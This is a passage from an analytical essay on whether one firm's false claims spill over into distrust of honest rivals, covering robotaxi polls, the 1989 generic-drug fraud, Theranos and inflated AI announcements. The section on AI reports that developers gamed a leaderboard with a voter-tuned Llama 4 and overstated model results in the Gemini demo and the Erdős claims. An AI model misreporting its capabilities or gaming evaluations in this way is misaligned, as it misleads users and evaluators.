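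YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 the public's general impression of Waymo worsened while more people considered using it. This resembles the example in which firm B gained customers as trust in it fell. The most likely reason for the growing interest is that Waymo now operates in more places. The worsening impression could be due to Tesla, to Waymo's own crashes, or to annoyance at its cars in the street.

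People who live where Waymo operates are more favourable to robotaxis. Kothari reported these results in January 2026 from a survey of more than 3,000 Americans:

| Answer | Where Waymo operates | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis should be legal | 52% | 34% |
| Parents who would let their children ride in one | 30% | 12% |
| Women who worry more about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by a human driver | 56% | 69% |

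Waymo's service areas at the time included San Francisco, where Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian, Austin, where Tesla launched its robotaxis, and Phoenix, whose suburbs include Tempe. If these episodes had caused deep and lasting local distrust, people in those places should have been less favourable than other Americans, but they were more favourable. One explanation is that they have seen thousands of uneventful Waymo trips and can judge the company by that record. In the worked example with the regulator, such a record would also protect a bystander.

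But Waymo chose those cities, and it had good reason to choose places where people and officials already liked the idea. The survey also combined all the service areas, so the results for San Francisco alone might be different. A fairer test would be to survey people in the same city before and after Waymo arrived, and compare the change with that in a similar city without it.

Waymo operates in Los Angeles, but most of the county's residents surveyed by the University of Southern California were still sceptical of driverless taxis' safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The survey covered 1,280 people between February and May 2026, and only 5 percent had used a driverless taxi in the period it asked about. Most people in a Waymo city therefore have direct experience of the cars only from seeing them go by. They can learn something about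 how the cars drive that way, but nothing about how honestly the company reports crashes.

### Is the public becoming more or less trusting?

National polls show that most Americans distrust driverless taxis, but they differ on the trend. In August 2025, YouGov found that 74 percent had little or no trust in them and 53 percent would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. A Pew survey cited by The Texas Tribune in September 2026 found that only 23 percent were at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car.

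Going by AAA's figures, fear of self-driving cars seems to have eased since the Tempe crash. But Gallup found that more Americans considered human-driven cars the safest option in 2025 than in 2018. People may have become less afraid of riding in a self-driving car but more doubtful that it is safer than a human driver, which is the claim the companies most want them to believe. Such a change would be consistent with years of exaggerated promises, but also with years of news about crashes.

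Distrust of self-driving cars can be widespread without a local scandal. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars, although none of the Uber, Cruise and Tesla cases happened in Britain. Britons can read American news, but their unease suggests that much of the American distrust would exist without those cases.

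Distrust can also lead people to ask for stricter rules without rejecting the technology. In a June 2026 poll, Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). Such standards would apply to every operator, including those that had never misled anyone.

The pollster that surveyed Americans in August 2025 asked about robotaxis again in March 2026, so it has results from before and after California's ruling against Tesla. In August, about 70 percent would not ride in one. In March, 53 percent of 2,081 consumers said no and another 26 percent gave a "not currently" answer, according to TechYes. The share refusing therefore fell to 53 percent or rose to 79 percent, depending on whether "not currently" counts as a refusal. If the pollster had kept the same wording and asked about Waymo and Tesla separately,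 the two surveys could have shown how the ruling affected Waymo, if at all.

Tesla's overclaiming may affect trust in Waymo more as the two companies become more alike. For years Tesla sold cars that needed a driver, while Waymo ran taxis that did not, so an informed observer had good reason to judge them separately. In September 2026 Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, on the streets of Austin (Fortune, 2026). Now that both companies ask passengers to ride without a driver, a false safety claim by Tesla would give people more reason to doubt Waymo than Tesla's product names ever did.

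## What has happened in drugs, gene therapy and blood testing?

In the self-driving cases, people often learned of an injury and a false statement together. The American generic drug scandal of 1989 is easier to interpret because, although several companies faked test results, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of no patient whom their drugs had harmed. A death in a 1999 gene therapy trial and the collapse of the blood-testing start-up Theranos are harder to interpret, because in both cases some of the developers who had seemed uninvolved turned out to have faults of their own.

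### Faked tests of generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug whose patent has expired. Since 1984 its maker has not had to repeat the original safety and effectiveness trials. The maker must show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs about the same amount of the active ingredient at about the same rate. The maker usually hires a laboratory to run that test and supplies the capsules.

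Mylan Laboratories, a generic drug maker in Pittsburgh, suspected that competitors were paying FDA reviewers, so it hired a private investigator. The investigator searched an FDA official's rubbish and found evidence that the official had accepted furniture and a free trip from another company, according to the Associated Press' *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe* (1992). Congressional hearings made the bribery public in May 1989.

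A separate fraud then came to light at Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, which had won approval for its copy of the blood-pressure drug Dyazide. *Generic Drug Substitution* (Fukumoto, 1990), a study for Hawaii's legislature, describes how an employee sent the laboratory Dyazide capsules in place of Vitarine's own, so the test compared Dyazide with itself. Bolar Pharmaceutical did the same with an antibiotic. Five other companies rigged their applications in other ways, usually by falsifying the size of their test batches. By July 1991, four FDA employees had accepted illegal gifts and eleven companies had falsified data, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991).

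The FDA said at first it had found no evidence that the bribes sped up approvals. Scott Morton (1997), in *The Objectives of the FDA's Office of Generic Drugs*, found that companies later caught in fraud or corruption had received approval nine months faster on average, after allowing for other differences. Faked data may explain part of that gap, since good-looking results raise fewer questions. Either way, honest companies were falling behind before anyone exposed the cheating. Mylan's chief executive said the alternative to acting was to "sit back and watch our company slowly wither away and die", according to the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter.

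### What the FDA found when it checked

The scandal led the FDA to test far more generic drugs than usual and to inspect the factories of the 20 largest makers. Fukumoto and a 1990 Pink Sheet article give the main results.

| What the FDA checked | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of the 30 most-prescribed generics and their brand-name counterparts | nearly 2,500 | 27 samples failed quality standards |
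| Batches of 24 generic and brand-name drugs with little room for error in the dose | 429 | 5 batches failed |
| Leftover samples from the 20 largest makers' bioequivalence tests | more than 1,500 | one product switched |
| Factories of the 20 largest makers | 20 companies | more than half broke production rules |

About 1 percent of samples failed in each of the two surveys of drugs on the market. The failure rate in the larger survey was in line with the FDA's surveys over the previous five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No ‘Poison Pills’* recorded that the FDA commissioner, Frank Young, told Congress that "poison pills were not approved".

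But the FDA had not retested bioequivalence, the property that companies had faked, because it lacked the time and money to measure it in so many drugs. It instead checked properties such as strength, purity and how well the pills dissolved. The results were good evidence that the pills contained what they should, but weaker evidence that patients absorbed them like the originals. Capsules that one laboratory had kept from earlier tests gave more direct evidence about the fraud. The FDA examined them after learning of Vitarine's switch and found only one more switch, Bolar's.

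The factory inspections were less reassuring. Inspectors found violations at more than half of the plants, compared with about a third ordinarily. But the FDA had sent its best inspectors for unusually thorough visits, which would turn up more faults even at an average factory. The Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems* reports that an earlier round had found problems at 10 of 12 companies, but that the FDA had picked those companies because it suspected them. John Dingell, the congressman leading the investigation, nevertheless asked "whether the industry can be trusted to supply accurate information to the FDA".

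How much suspicion an average company deserved depends on which companies it is grouped with. The eleven companies that had falsified data by 1991 were about 3 percent of the industry's 350 manufacturers. But 30 to 50 companies made most of the drugs, and if all eleven had been among the top 50, they would have made up 22 percent of that group.

### Who lost and who gained

In a Gallup poll in autumn 1989, 77 percent of people who used generic drugs said the scandal had shaken their confidence in generics. Fukumoto took the figure from Consumer Reports. The poll relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed, and it covered generics from the guilty companies as well as those from other companies.

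Any loss of confidence in generic drugs did not hold back the market for long. Vaczek (1994) reported in Supermarket News that the rate of generic use rose from 34 percent in 1991 to 40 percent in 1994, and credited growing confidence among patients, doctors and pharmacists. Trust was not the only reason, since a record number of brand-name drugs were also losing their patents.

Doctors and officials reacted differently. The Pink Sheet reported that the American Academy of Family Physicians opposed "blanket" substitution of generics for brand-name drugs, although hospital pharmacists had urged it to wait for objective scientific data. In November 1989, Hawaii's drug board voted to keep letting pharmacists substitute generic versions of four epilepsy drugs, for which small differences in dose can matter a great deal. Its main reason was that any doctor or patient could already insist on a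 particular brand, which made a rule against every generic maker less necessary.

The clearest harm to innocent companies came through the FDA's approval process. The agency had approved 246 generic applications in the last three months of 1987, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA ANDA REVIEWS ARE KEEPING PACE WITH APPLICATIONS*. In 1989 its generics division "virtually shut down", in the newsletter's words. Mylan, the company that had exposed the bribery, won three approvals that year, down from eight in the year before the scandal broke. Mylan's drop alone could be chance, but approvals nearly stopped for the whole industry.

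Scott Morton's study comes closer than the research on share prices or opinion to measuring how a regulator treats companies after a scandal. Approvals became much slower in the years after the scandal, and Scott Morton takes this as a sign that the FDA's resources affect its speed. Other evidence fits with this. The agency's staff, excluding new work on AIDS, had shrunk from 7,816 in 1980 to 6,829 in 1989, and manufacturers complained of poor staffing in a 1990 survey by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). An honest company can therefore lose months because its regulator is overstretched, even if nobody doubts its claims.

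Another of Scott Morton's results looks more like distrust. After the scandal, the FDA gave less weight to a company's earlier technical experience. In the worked example, firm B's record of passing audits protected it when firm A was exposed. If some FDA reviewers had taken bribes, old approvals were weaker evidence, and a good record would have protected a company less. However, the FDA also revised its standards after the scandal, so the experience may have become out of date. The effect also counts as spillover only if it held for companies that had not cheated.

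Some companies were at risk because they had hired the same laboratory. The FDA investigated 14 laboratories that ran about 95 percent of bioequivalence studies for generic makers. One of them, Biodecision, ran about 150 studies a year and had roughly 150 clients, including some brand-name makers. Inspectors found faults in 11 of its studies, such as reporting some results and ignoring others. The FDA said it would delay any pending approval until it had resolved the doubts about the supporting study. A client that had done nothing wrong could therefore have its drug delayed, but doubts about the drug's own study were a much better reason for delay than being in the same industry as Vitarine.

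Mylan's share price rose 173 percent in 1989, compared with 37.5 percent for the Pink Sheet's index of drug companies. The newsletter attributed this to Mylan's image as the good guy in a growing market with fewer competitors, whose reputations were tarnished. Part of the rise probably came from Mylan's share in a new Parkinson's drug with potential sales of more than $100 million a year. Few bystanders could expect a similar gain, since Mylan had itself exposed the wrongdoing and become famous for it.

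SmithKline Beecham, the maker of Dyazide, regained its monopoly on the drug in mid-1989 when the generic competition disappeared. The company benefited from this without anyone having to trust it more.

By 1992 one analyst estimated that about a fifth of the generic drug industry had disappeared. A spokesman for its trade association said the scandal had driven out some small companies along with some of the guilty ones. Tougher competition for fewer expiring patents had also been hurting generic makers since 1987, so the scandal does not account for every closure.

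### Penalties for offenders and rules for everyone

The FDA's 1991 policy is aimed at the company that lied, and competitors' applications can continue. If an applicant has submitted false data or bribed an official, the agency investigates which of its applications are affected and generally stops reviewing their scientific content until it knows whether the data are reliable. A company whose application contains fraudulent data normally has to submit a new one. It must also remove the people responsible from any authority over FDA matters and hire outside consultants, who send their findings to the agency and the company at the same time.

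The policy is still in force, but it applies to few companies. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* names four drug makers, including the Indian company Ranbaxy, which the agency added in 2009. Superpharm, one of the companies caught in the 1989 scandal, is still on the list although it is out of business.

Congress went further in the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, which says that "significant corruption" had occurred in the approval of generics. If a court convicts a company of a federal felony connected with a generic drug application, the government must bar the company from submitting more, under the U.S. Code section *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1991), the White House had objected to making the ban mandatory for corporations. The FDA's lists of current and expired bans on drug applications include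 individuals but no companies. The threat of a ban may have deterred companies, or prosecutors may have avoided convictions that would put a large manufacturer out of business.

The scandal also burdened companies that had no part in it, though less. Drug applicants, including brand-name companies, had to certify in their applications that they had not used anyone under a ban. Pink Sheet's *CERTIFICATION STATEMENTS REQUIRED BY GENERIC DEBARMENT LEGISLATION* describes the FDA asking companies to amend applications they had already filed. Signing a statement takes little work, and honest generic makers were burdened more by the extra paperwork and closer review that followed the scandal, which applied regardless of their record.

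### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Ten years later, a death in a gene therapy trial led officials to discover that many research centres had the same fault. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of a liver disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. In September 1999, doctors in a University of Pennsylvania trial infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later.

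FDA investigators found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions that the researchers should have reported promptly. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before his infusion. In 2005, the university settled federal allegations of false statements for about $517,000, without admitting them.

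The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000. It had already stopped two cancer trials by the drug company Schering-Plough that used a similar virus. The virus itself might have been dangerous, so stopping those trials was a sensible precaution even if Schering-Plough had hidden nothing.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, also required reports of harm to volunteers. After Gelsinger's death, it asked other researchers using the same type of virus to send in any reports they had failed to submit. Of the 691 reports of serious adverse events it eventually had, researchers had submitted only 39 (about 6 percent) on time.

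That figure may make the field look worse than it was. An adverse event is any harm during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it, and many of the volunteers were already seriously ill. Researchers also reported separately to the FDA, so it may have known about events missing from the NIH's files. Still, one university could not have been responsible for so many late reports.

Much of the distrust of other centres was therefore not spillover in the strict sense, because their own conduct justified it. Gelsinger's death prompted officials to examine these centres, and they found late reporting. Centres that had reported everything on time were true bystanders, but they too had to comply when, in March 2000, the government required more detailed plans for monitoring gene therapy trials. Comparing them with the late reporters would separate spillover from distrust that centres had earned.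 If both groups lost similar numbers of volunteers and grants, the centres that reported on time lost them because of others' faults.

Long-term trends can't replace that comparison, because gene therapy soon had other problems. In 2002 a child in a French trial developed leukaemia as a result of treatment, and regulators halted similar trials. The field eventually recovered, and in December 2017 the FDA approved Luxturna, a treatment for an inherited form of blindness that uses a different type of virus.

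### Theranos and its unpublished evidence

Theranos claimed that it could run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. It could sell them without proving its methods to the FDA, because the agency did not normally review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. By 2014, investors valued the company at about $9 billion.

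In early 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, wrote an article in the medical journal JAMA criticising what he called "stealth research". He found plenty of press coverage of Theranos but no peer-reviewed studies of its technology. Without published results, other scientists could not tell whether the company had made a breakthrough or was exaggerating.

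That October, John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on ordinary machines made by other companies. A former employee said the company's own device had handled only 15 types of test in December 2014, although Theranos advertised more than 240. Federal inspectors then found problems at its California laboratory that put patients in immediate danger, and in 2016 the company voided two years of results from the device. It closed in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

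Outsiders could have checked some of Theranos's claims earlier by buying its tests, although they could not have checked the accuracy of a test that was not yet on sale this way. In 2015, a team led by researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York had 60 healthy adults take the same tests from Theranos and two large conventional laboratories. Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the other two.

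In 2019 Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and Ioannidis found that most other health start-ups worth more than $1 billion had also published little or nothing in the peer-reviewed literature. An investor who began asking every diagnostics company for published data after Theranos was therefore responding to a real weakness in the industry. But secrecy is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than late safety reports, because a company with a working invention may want to hide it from competitors.

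Some investors kept funding blood testing after the first revelations about Theranos in October 2015. Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer, raised more than $900 million in March 2017. But Grail had grown out of Illumina, the leading maker of gene-sequencing machines, and was planning unusually large trials, so its success is a poor guide to the prospects of a small company working on finger-prick tests. Founders' stories of being compared to Theranos are also weak evidence, since start-ups fail to raise money for many reasons. A fair test would compare finger-prick companies with other diagnostics companies, before and after October 2015, on money raised, time to FDA approval and press coverage.

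The Theranos scandal also did not lead to lasting federal review of every laboratory's tests. The FDA had proposed such review in 2014, before Theranos was exposed, and shelved the plan in 2016. It adopted a rule in 2024, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025. Honest laboratories avoided a new burden, but they also lacked an official check that could have distinguished them from a company making false claims like those of Theranos.

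### Does medicine's system of checks protect honest companies?

Officials reviewing a new drug can examine the trial results themselves instead of relying on the company's summary. Erick Turner and colleagues showed how much this matters in 2008 by comparing the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51 percent positive.

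Public registration is meant to give outsiders some of the same protection. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many trials to register them and later post the results, so that bad results do not go unreported. But a 2020 study in The Lancet found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41 percent of the trials whose results were due.

Inspection can catch lies that a review of documents would miss. American Therapeutics recorded a batch of test capsules as its own, but FDA inspectors found capsules bearing another manufacturer's marks, according to Pink Sheet's *SUPERPHARM BIO SAMPLE SWITCH ALLEGED*. Physical samples can also clear an honest company by proving what it submitted, so after the generic scandal the FDA began requiring companies and laboratories to keep capsules from bioequivalence tests.

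Younger industries have less independent checking. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and AI developers run most of the tests on their own models. When one company's claim turns out to be false, officials have fewer independent records to help them judge whether a careful competitor deserves the same suspicion.

But official checks protect honest companies only if people trust the checkers. In the worked example, an audit that let through a fifth of false claims restored belief in B to 86 percent after A's exposure. If people thought the audit let through three-fifths of them, belief in B would reach only 67 percent. Honest generic makers had a similar problem in 1989, because the bribery cast doubt on the FDA approval they relied on for credibility. That helps explain why the manufacturers in the inspector general's survey wanted the FDA to keep testing drugs already on the market,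 even though they complained about its reviews.

Doctors' trust in the FDA seems to have held up since. *Physicians’ Trust in the FDA’s Use of Product-Specific Pathways*, based on a 2016 survey, found that physicians held largely positive views of how the agency approves generics. But about three-quarters of health professionals in another survey did not know, or were not sure, whether drugs made abroad met strict FDA standards, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In the FDA's tests, all the products sampled met official standards for dose and dissolution, though 11 manufacturers fell short of a tougher benchmark for consistency.

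Critics say the agency tests too little to justify that confidence. ProPublica found that the FDA had not routinely tested drugs even from factories it had banned from the American market for serious violations. ProPublica also had several widely used generics tested and found two samples with irregularities that experts said could make them less effective. Clark-Joseph (2026), testifying to the Senate for the testing company Valisure, disputed the FDA's long-standing position that all approved drugs are equal in quality. Valisure has a commercial interest in more testing, but a blanket assurance does leave people unable to tell good manufacturers from bad ones once they stop believing it.

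The FDA has sometimes made that harder by keeping information secret. After finding fraud at Cetero, a laboratory that tested drugs for other companies, the agency had to reassess the medicines that relied on Cetero's work. It refused to name them because it considered the names confidential commercial information, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. Officials said they had found no sign of harm to patients and did not want to alarm the public. Reporters identified only five of the drugs. Publishing the full list would have brought suspicion on some manufacturers that had done nothing wrong, but it would have cleared companies that had never used Cetero.

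## What have inflated AI boasts and warnings done to later ones?

No agency checks AI companies' announcements before the public reads them, the way the FDA checks drug applications, so journalists, competitors and users have to catch the inflated ones. Between December 2023 and October 2025, they caught Google, Meta and OpenAI exaggerating what their models had done. None of these capability claims involved an accident, so any loss of trust came from the claims themselves.

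### Google's edited Gemini video

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which the AI seemed to watch a person draw a duck and comment aloud as they drew. The video had a million views within about a day. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg then reported how Google had made it. According to Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*, staff had given Gemini still images from the footage with typed prompts and edited together the successful answers. Google added the spoken conversation later.

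Google had disclosed some of this. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* that a note under the video mentioned shortened answers and reduced delays, and that a simultaneous blog post showed how Google had made the demonstration. A few days later, Google vice president Sissie Hsiao insisted that the video was "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Gemini's answers may well have been genuine, but viewers would have concluded that it could follow live video and speech, which the demonstration had not tested. The video therefore resembles the selective disclosure in the Cruise case, though the stakes were much lower.

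TechCrunch suggested that Google's Gemini demo video might leave users with less confidence in the company's technology or integrity. In BGR's *Google's amazing Gemini AI demo was a big fake*, one writer said he preferred to stick with ChatGPT and that the video was not reassuring from a company he wanted to trust to develop AI safely. He now doubted Google's safety as well as its abilities, while OpenAI gained from the contrast. This is one person's reaction, and no poll measured trust in other developers before and after the video.

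When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o five months after the episode, it noted that its videos ran at real-time speed. It may have been responding to doubts about edited demonstrations, or just showing how fast the model was.

### A special Llama 4 for the leaderboard

LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised a score that put it second in LMArena's ranking. But the score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned to please human voters, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement did mention an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have noticed this.

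After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the special version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the ordinary version ranked below several older competitors and that one user found it in 32nd place. It still did well on a broader index of test results, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release.

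LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model (Willison, 2025). It also announced that it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion. Those policies apply to every developer, whether or not anyone distrusts it, and they probably helped the other developers. Meta's customised model had ranked above theirs, and a high ranking is worth more if customers know they can use the model that earned it.

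Some doubt about other companies' rankings was reasonable anyway. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that LMArena had let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer could therefore get an inflated ranking without tuning a model for the voters or breaking a rule.

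### Ten problems that other people had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of hard problems, many still unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). Bloom's site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

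Finding the existing solutions was useful, but it was a literature search. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the result, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions. The Decoder reported that the claim was quickly refuted. Bloom could correct it without access to OpenAI because he knew what "open" meant on his own website.

*OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called OpenAI's mistake "embarrassing" and that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, joked about it. The press quoted them even though Google had made the Gemini video and Meta had submitted the special Llama 4. If the public had blamed all AI developers equally for each exaggeration, competitors would have had little to gain by drawing attention to this one.

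Olson, who had reported on the Gemini video, took the Erdős mistake as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), Olson also wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. But according to Bloom, the model had found references, and OpenAI's staff had described them as new solutions. Here too, the doubt spread to OpenAI's other ambitions rather than to other companies.

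None of these cases clearly meets the third condition for a spillover, that outsiders treated a bystander differently because of the exposed claim. LMArena's new rules come closest. This doesn't prove that there was no effect, since nobody seems to have looked for one. For example, these reports would not show whether readers became slightly more sceptical of every AI demonstration after December 2023.

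### A proof that a computer could check

On September 8, 2026, eleven months after the Erdős mistake, OpenAI announced a much bigger mathematical result. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI solved the problem by proving that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it infinite speed at some point after a finite time.

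OpenAI had already embarrassed itself over mathematics, and some of the same people were involved again. But this time it published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the check "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, and Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

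OpenAI's record mattered so little because a nearly perfect check makes the reputation of a company, and of its industry, almost irrelevant. The worked example with the regulator shows why. There, an audit that passed a fifth of false claims left some of the scandal's damage to firm B in place. If the audit instead passed every honest claim and only one false claim in a thousand, belief in B would rise above 99.9 percent with or without the scandal.

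Lean cannot check whether a company has described its theorem fairly. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). He warns that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on the wording of the statement to be proved, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published documents narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not. For example, OpenAI's proof has a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but most people who saw the headlines would not have known about the force.

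Credit remained in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, to work on closely related problems. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed rumours had prompted its effort, but said its agents began work on September 1, two days before Buckmaster contacted the company. Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts, models or proof.

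Outsiders can't settle this the way they settled the mathematics, because the evidence is in private conversations and OpenAI's records. OpenAI said it had not looked at the pair's user data. It also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

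Mills said the core question was whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. That question also applies to Google and Anthropic. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage their subject. They objected to a race among companies, so the declaration isn't clear evidence that OpenAI's conduct hurt its competitors' reputations. No one has shown that OpenAI made a false statement about the pair's data.

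Mathematicians also did not need to trust Buckmaster and Alpöge just because they had complained. In November, the two released their own computer-checkable proof of blow-up without any outside force, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

### When a developer calls its own model dangerous

A warning is usually harder to check than a proof. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of malicious uses such as fake news. The company called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Critics accused it of spreading fear and hype while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November.

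OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, which could mean that the danger had been small or that its caution had worked. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model, so anyone who wanted to misuse such a system could have done so from then on. The copy may have been slightly worse, and some misuse could have gone unnoticed, but its release favours the first explanation, because OpenAI's caution can't explain a lack of misuse after August as easily as before it.

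Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 was more specific. Security experts with access could test how well the model found and exploited software flaws, though experts still disagreed about how alarmed to be.

More evidence came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other was a better attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it works only on a simplified version that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real one. Anthropic said that neither attack affected any system in use.

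Green explained that the HAWK attack was easy to check. If Anthropic shared its code, anyone could run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify because it only sped up an already impractical attack. Both results make it more plausible that Mythos was a powerful tool for security research, though attacking a proposed signature scheme is different from breaking into a company's computers.

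In September 2026 OpenAI took a less drastic approach with its Astra model. It announced that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, but planned to release the model broadly and at first limit only its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A partial release lets thousands of ordinary users judge whether the rest of the model is as capable as OpenAI says, though they cannot test the abilities that prompted the warning.

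### Are the warnings marketing?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the Italian AI company Domyn, are among those who see such warnings as self-interested. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is extremely powerful. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public while trying to assure governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Warnings may also encourage regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

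Sharka has an interest of his own, since Domyn competes with the companies giving the warnings, while Ferguson does not sell AI. But neither man's view of the companies' motives shows whether a particular model is dangerous, because a company can profit from a true warning.

Developers reply that testing for dangerous abilities and reporting them early gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this reason in December 2026 for testing what their models could do against encryption. Holding a model back also costs a company sales, at least for a while. But the company may lose little if it sells early access to a few large customers, or nothing if it isn't yet ready to serve the model to millions of people.

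A warning is weaker evidence of danger if developers may be issuing it for publicity. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and developers warn about 18 of them and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Then 18 of the 26 warnings are justified, so a model that gets a warning has a 69 percent chance of being dangerous. But if developers seeking publicity warn about 48 of the harmless models, only 18 of 66 warnings are justified, and the chance falls to 27 percent.

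One developer's inflated warning could hurt another developer. If outsiders discover that company A gave a warning for publicity, they may decide that the whole industry does this more than they had thought. They will then take company B's warning less seriously, even if B has only ever warned about real dangers. This could be worse than lost sales, because people may fail to prepare for a danger that B has correctly identified.

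Joint warnings tie companies' reputations together more directly. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If such a warning proves wrong, outsiders have good reason to blame everyone who signed it. The letter did give a rough timeframe, so people can check the warning against the attacks that follow.

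In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already issued a similar warning, saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. These agencies have no product to sell, which makes a purely commercial explanation of the companies' warning less likely. But they may have learned much of what they knew about the newest models from the companies that built them, in which case the two warnings are not independent.

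### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

There are good measurements of how people respond to repeated warnings about tornadoes, but not about AI. Economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). For each area, they calculated the false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. They tested whether tornadoes hurt more people in areas with higher ratios, after allowing for other differences.

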